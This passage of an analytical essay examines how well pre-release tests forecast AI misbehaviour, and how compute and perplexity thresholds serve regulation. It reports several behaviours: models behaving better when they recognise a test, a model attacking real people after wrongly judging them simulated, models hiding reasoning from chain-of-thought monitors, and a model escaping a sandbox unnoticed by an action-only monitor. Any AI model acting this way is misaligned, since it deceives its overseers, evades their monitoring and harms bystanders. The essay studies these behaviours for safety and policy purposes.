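The first row of the table measures only whether a model can identify a test when asked. A forecast depends more on whether the model notices a test without being asked and then acts differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, tested Anthropic's models on a programming task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.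 The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and it told the models about the test rather than leaving them to notice it. But if the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises will make it look more honest than it is.

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real tasks from Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of attempts in the test, compared with 5% to 24% in real use.

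The models' guesses about what was being tested seem to have mattered more than their awareness of being tested. When they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61% of attempts. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, they succeeded in only 23%, presumably because they treated the warnings as part of the trick. The test only approximately matched the real tasks, so some of the gap may have other causes. Still, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour will always be worse than the test suggests.

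Newer models also seem to recognise tests more often. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's system card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended.

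Anthropic looked for a stronger sign in its own tests of Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal workings and counting the transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to influence a substantial choice. The share was 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust Anthropic's published rates of misbehaviour up or down.

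Simulated conversations may not avoid this problem for long. OpenAI warned in December 2026 that stronger models notice smaller inconsistencies in the results of simulated tools, so newer models may recognize a simulation that older ones did not. The low rates that Williams and colleagues found were for ordinary chats with GPT-5.2, which is now about a year old.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During one of AISI's hacking evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated too. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues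 therefore advise testers to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. A developer who excluded all such cases would have had no warning of this kind of incident.

### Graders that depend on the model's reasoning

Deployment simulation needs graders that can recognise misbehaviour, and for some kinds the graders rely on the model's chain of thought. Williams and colleagues count a fact as invented only if the model indicates in its reasoning that the fact isn't true and then presents it as true. If a future model stopped writing down such doubts, the measured rate would fall to zero even if the model deceived users as often as before. The forecast would still look accurate, because the developer's graders would miss the same kind of case before and after release.

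AISI's tests suggest that chains of thought are becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, though this is still hard for them over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in real use.

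Graders that see only a model's actions miss some misbehaviour too. AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

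These figures show what models do when told to escape, so they don't predict how often a model would try on its own. But they are a reason to doubt very low measured rates of hidden misbehaviour.

### Failures too rare to appear

Even perfect graders can't count a failure that doesn't occur in the sample. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations, and the developer simulates 1 million. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

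(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

Suppose a model fails in one of every 10 million conversations, and its developer simulates one million conversations before release. The developer has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten failures daily. If the developer does see one failure, the obvious estimate of the rate is one in a million, which is ten times too high. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations.

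Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for this. Suppose the failure happens only in conversations about one subject, which makes up 0.1% of the total. Within that group it occurs once in 10,000 conversations. If the developer simulates 100,000 conversations from the group, it should see about ten failures, and it can then calculate the overall rate:

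0.001 × 10/100,000 = 1 in 10,000,000

The developer would have to search about 100 million old conversations to find 100,000 on that subject, but a small, cheap model could do the sorting. A greater difficulty is guessing which conversations are risky. If the failures happen in other conversations, the corrected estimate will be zero.

ARC's earlier paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares a similar technique, called importance sampling, with other methods on a much simpler problem, estimating how often a model produces one particular token (a piece of text).

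Tail extrapolation could also help, because it uses requests that come close to failing. A developer could take real conversations from a simulation, measure the elicitation probability of each and extend the fitted line to the full scale of use. Jones and colleagues have checked their method only up to 500,000 requests, far below the billions that a popular model answers. They argue that reaching billions takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. This is true if the line stays straight, but a forecast based on ten points can go badly wrong over that distance. A smooth trend may not continue beyond the measured range, as the sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models show.

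### Yesterday's users

Both methods use requests that don't come from the new model's users. Jones and colleagues used requests written by a model, and OpenAI's deployment simulation tests the new model on requests from conversations with its previous release. As with deepfakes, how often a model misbehaves depends on what people ask for as well as on how it responds. If a new feature made requests for help with harassment 20 times as common, the deployment simulation's forecast for such help would be too low by a factor of 20, even if the developer had correctly predicted how the model would respond to each request.

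The approach worked as well as it did partly because people used each GPT-5 model much as they had used the one before. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show it would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The studies of ordinary use found that requests for pictures jumped after one such change, when ChatGPT got better at generating images. Similarly, millions of sexualised images followed once people could use Grok to alter each other's photos in public on X, and earlier conversations with Grok would have been little help in predicting them.

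A developer could add to its records the conversations it expects a new feature to attract, but it would have to guess what share of all conversations they would make up, which is what it hoped to learn from the records. A small trial with real users would give better evidence, though the first people to try a feature may use it differently from those who arrive after it becomes popular.

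## Which laws and release decisions rest on tests of the model alone?

OpenAI could forecast misbehaviour from old conversations because it had so many of them. Legislators writing a law about models that don't exist yet have no comparable data, and neither does a company about to release a model with a new ability. Both still have to decide in advance which models need extra care, and they have mostly relied on measurements of the model or its training, such as the amount of computation used to train it or its score on a test of a dangerous skill.

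### Thresholds for training computation

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A system usually counts as high-risk because of its intended use, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists education, employment, law enforcement and border management as examples. A general-purpose model can count as a "systemic risk" before anyone knows how people will use it. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could go into many machines.

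Under Article 51 of the Act, regulators presume that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers do with decimal numbers. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training computation
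- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

American states have set a higher threshold. The table's EU figures come from Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, and its American figures come from La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the proposal in the last row.

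| Rule | Which models or companies it covers |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models that can do many tasks, from 10²³ operations |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning; extra duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations |
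| Anthropic's proposed federal rules | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |

User numbers are the only entries on the EU's list that describe use. A regulator could have used them to spot ChatGPT's sudden popularity. But the Commission can count users only after release, and it can't tell from a count what those users are doing.

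The rules about intended use also depend on a forecast, because customers may not use a system as its provider intended. Anthropic intended Claude Code for programming, but people soon used it to plan holidays. The Act partly addresses this by giving the legal duties of a provider to a company that changes a system's purpose.

For now, the EU is relying mainly on its rules about models. The Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, but most rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. One exception is the ban on "nudification" systems, which began this month and depends on what a system foreseeably produces.

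### Frontier models below the threshold

A computation threshold works well only if the most capable models also took the most computation to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably less.

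Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to an Austrian regulator's estimate cited by Digital Magazin. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations therefore used at most 2.6 times as much computation, which can explain at most a small part of the progress between 2024 and 2026. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, although it would still need a lot of computation to run experiments and generate training data.

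California's law may still cover Anthropic. La Nación reports that it applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes the training after the first, main stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the company's largest models having exceeded 10²⁶. But the law requires a published report only for new models above the threshold, so a very capable model below it would not need one.

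Enhancements after training weaken the link further. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, most enhancements improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could then perform some tasks as well as one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶, yet the computation a regulator counts would hardly change.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵. This would cover more of the current models, but more efficient training would gradually make it outdated too. The company's proposed revenue and spending limits would cover the main developers even if their models became cheap to train, but would miss a small firm with an unusually efficient model.

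A computation threshold can still be a sensible way to decide who must do further tests. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training begins, and an inspector can check the figure without deciding what counts as dangerous. For this purpose, the threshold must be low enough that dangerous models exceed it, but it doesn't have to predict how anyone will use them. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that 10²⁶ is becoming too high.

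### Companies' promises to add safeguards

AI companies have mostly tied their own rules to capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and use biological weapons. The developer then promises to add the safeguards or hold the model back if tests show that it has such an ability or can't rule it out, which is often called an "if-then commitment". Sixteen companies signed such commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

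A capability threshold is more directly related to danger than a computation threshold, because it at least describes something harmful that the model could help with. But it needs an accurate test. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill their role in these commitments.

The biology and hacking tests support this warning. OpenAI turned on biology safeguards for GPT-5 without proof that they were needed. Anthropic's hacking tests of Claude Opus 4 had reassuring results, but these did little to predict the spying campaign that used Claude a few months later.

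These frameworks also cover a narrow range of harms. They suit rare catastrophes better than fraud, because years ago models passed any plausible threshold for writing fraudulent emails. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's list of capabilities and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users.

### Adding the attacker to the estimate

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) proposed a broader assessment. This second draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST (NIST AI 800-1) states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone" and also depend on attackers' motives, resources and constraints, on the applications that include the model, and on society's defences.

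These are roughly the factors in the earlier formula for expected harms that a test of the model can't measure. Controls on weapons materials, for example, may matter more than what the model can do. The draft covers only marginal risk.

It also acknowledges that misuse risk is hard to assess. A developer may lack the time, equipment or specialist knowledge to imitate a real attacker, and the most realistic tests could be dangerous or unethical. Cheap early benchmarks may suggest an ability that does not appear under realistic conditions, which is roughly what happened when beginners worked with AI in the laboratory in Cambridge.

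The U.S. AI Safety Institute didn't expect developers to get their estimates of misuse entirely right before release. One of the seven objectives in its draft is to monitor misuse and respond to it, and the draft gives app stores, sites that host models, researchers and the public a role in reporting what they find. Developers can use these reports to correct their first estimate, but they can act on the correction only while they control access to the model.

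The decision to publish weights depends most on forecasts. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, examined it in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The NTIA could not conclude whether open models posed more marginal risks than benefits, because extrapolating from their current capabilities and limitations was too difficult. It recommended that the government impose no restrictions for now, but collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

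This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, and the later jump in models' hacking ability shows why extrapolating would have been risky. But waiting for evidence also has consequences, because every model released in the meantime stays available. The government would also lack much of the evidence it most needs, since private use of open models leaves few records.

### Do rules about models miss where harm happens?

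Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that general-purpose models pose a more basic problem than inaccurate tests, because they have no single task to be tested on. Regulators learned to deal with AI from systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applications. An evaluator of such a system knows its purpose, can test it on the kind of data it will process, and can compare its answers with known outcomes. But the same general-purpose model might write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable content, or legal documents, where the worry is invented cases and leaked client information.

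A rule for the model has to leave out the details that make each of these uses risky. It relies mostly on technical properties, such as size or computation, and Wang and colleagues think such rules are broad but shallow. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that the harm also depends on users, the design of the application and the organisation around it, so developers who assess the model alone may be examining the wrong thing.

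They would mostly regulate uses and consequences instead. For biological weapons, a regulator would trace the steps from a harmful idea to a released pathogen and find out which obstacles AI removes and which remain. If AI makes the knowledge easier to get but not the materials, laboratory licences and checks on people who order biological materials become more important.

Technical rules also encourage evasion. Wang and colleagues describe EU regulation of crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, which inserts chosen genetic material. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

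Their argument fits much of the record of misuse. The surge in sexual images from Grok followed a change in X's features, and the translation that helped romance scammers would look harmless in any test. They would still accept rules for models if rules about use are impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and if the benefits outweigh the harm. They think filters against intimate images of real people might qualify, because the harm happens as soon as someone makes the image.

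### Who can act before release?

The usual reply is that someone has to act before the harmful use exists, and often only the model's first developer can. The U.S. AI Safety Institute concentrates on initial developers because they know most about how they built the model and control initial access to it. A safeguard they add can also reduce risk in many later products. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that these developers are few and have great influence over the firms that depend on them.

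This is a good argument for giving the first developer duties, but it doesn't make that developer's forecast more accurate. Lawmakers can require a company to test for biological dangers and protect its model's weights without assuming it knows what millions of customers will do. Blaming the company for a use it couldn't foresee is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues point out that courts don't hold telephone makers responsible for crimes people plan by phone.

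Regulators could also put duties on downstream developers, who fine-tune a model or build it into a product. These developers know more about the intended users than the first developer does, and they can remove safeguards or add abilities that the first developer never tested. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung found that downstream developers are so numerous and varied that direct rules would be hard to enforce and could stifle innovation. They expected that regulators would need to make the first developers limit the risks of later changes. They thought direct rules might also be justified where downstream developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

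The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 show how hard it is to decide which changes should count. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Fine-tuning, including the kind people use for deepfakes, typically needs far less. The rule therefore spares thousands of harmless small developers but also excludes nearly all the changes that have led to recorded misuse.

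A much lower threshold would cover those changes, but also almost everyone who fine-tunes a model. Responsibility for harm is also hard to divide. Wang and colleagues explain that product law can usually treat a faulty part separately from the machine that contains it, but nobody can cleanly separate a fine-tuned model into the original and the changes. A court would have to work out which caused the harm, and the developers might be in several countries.

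### Limits based on perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about using another measure of the model to slow AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's average loss, so a model guessing among four equally likely next tokens would have a perplexity of 4.

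Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea on 30 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

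Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. Models don't reach a maximum score on it, as they do on benchmarks, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. It could also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, but it doesn't identify them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's models made sharp gains in hacking and mathematics once their log-perplexity, which is the loss L, fell below 0.80. OpenAI matched the abilities to the values afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

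A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% on nine questions and 40% on the last, so it gets nine right, with a perplexity of about 1.74. The second gives the right answer a probability of 95% on eight questions and 30% on the other two. It gets only eight right, but its perplexity is lower, at about 1.33, because it gives the right answer a much higher probability on those eight.

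Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself described. Two are that companies use different data and that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Kaplan's main objection was the second. In later stages, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can greatly increase its abilities without changing the measured loss. The table gives figures that 机器之心 took from his post. The capability index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's, which combines many benchmarks.

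| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's measure, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index.

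Kaplan also thinks companies could easily manipulate the measure. To stay within a limit, a developer could change the last part of pretraining to make its loss look worse than it could be, without making the finished product worse. This would cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. But to make a model look worse on a broad index of abilities, the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about it.

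Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would give companies a reason to use smaller models and much more reinforcement learning. He considers this more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the average misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

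He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with an index of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research. His case against loss as the only limit is strong, but Pachocki had proposed other measurements too, so they disagree mostly about how much weight to give loss.

Both want to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. This danger is easier to predict from a measure of capability than fraud or propaganda is, because the first users are the developer's own researchers and everyone knows what they will use the model for. It can also arise before release. Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, and its staff were already using it although the company had not released it. A test that a developer runs only before public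 release would come too late, so Kaplan suggests that companies wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, and let outside evaluators examine it first.
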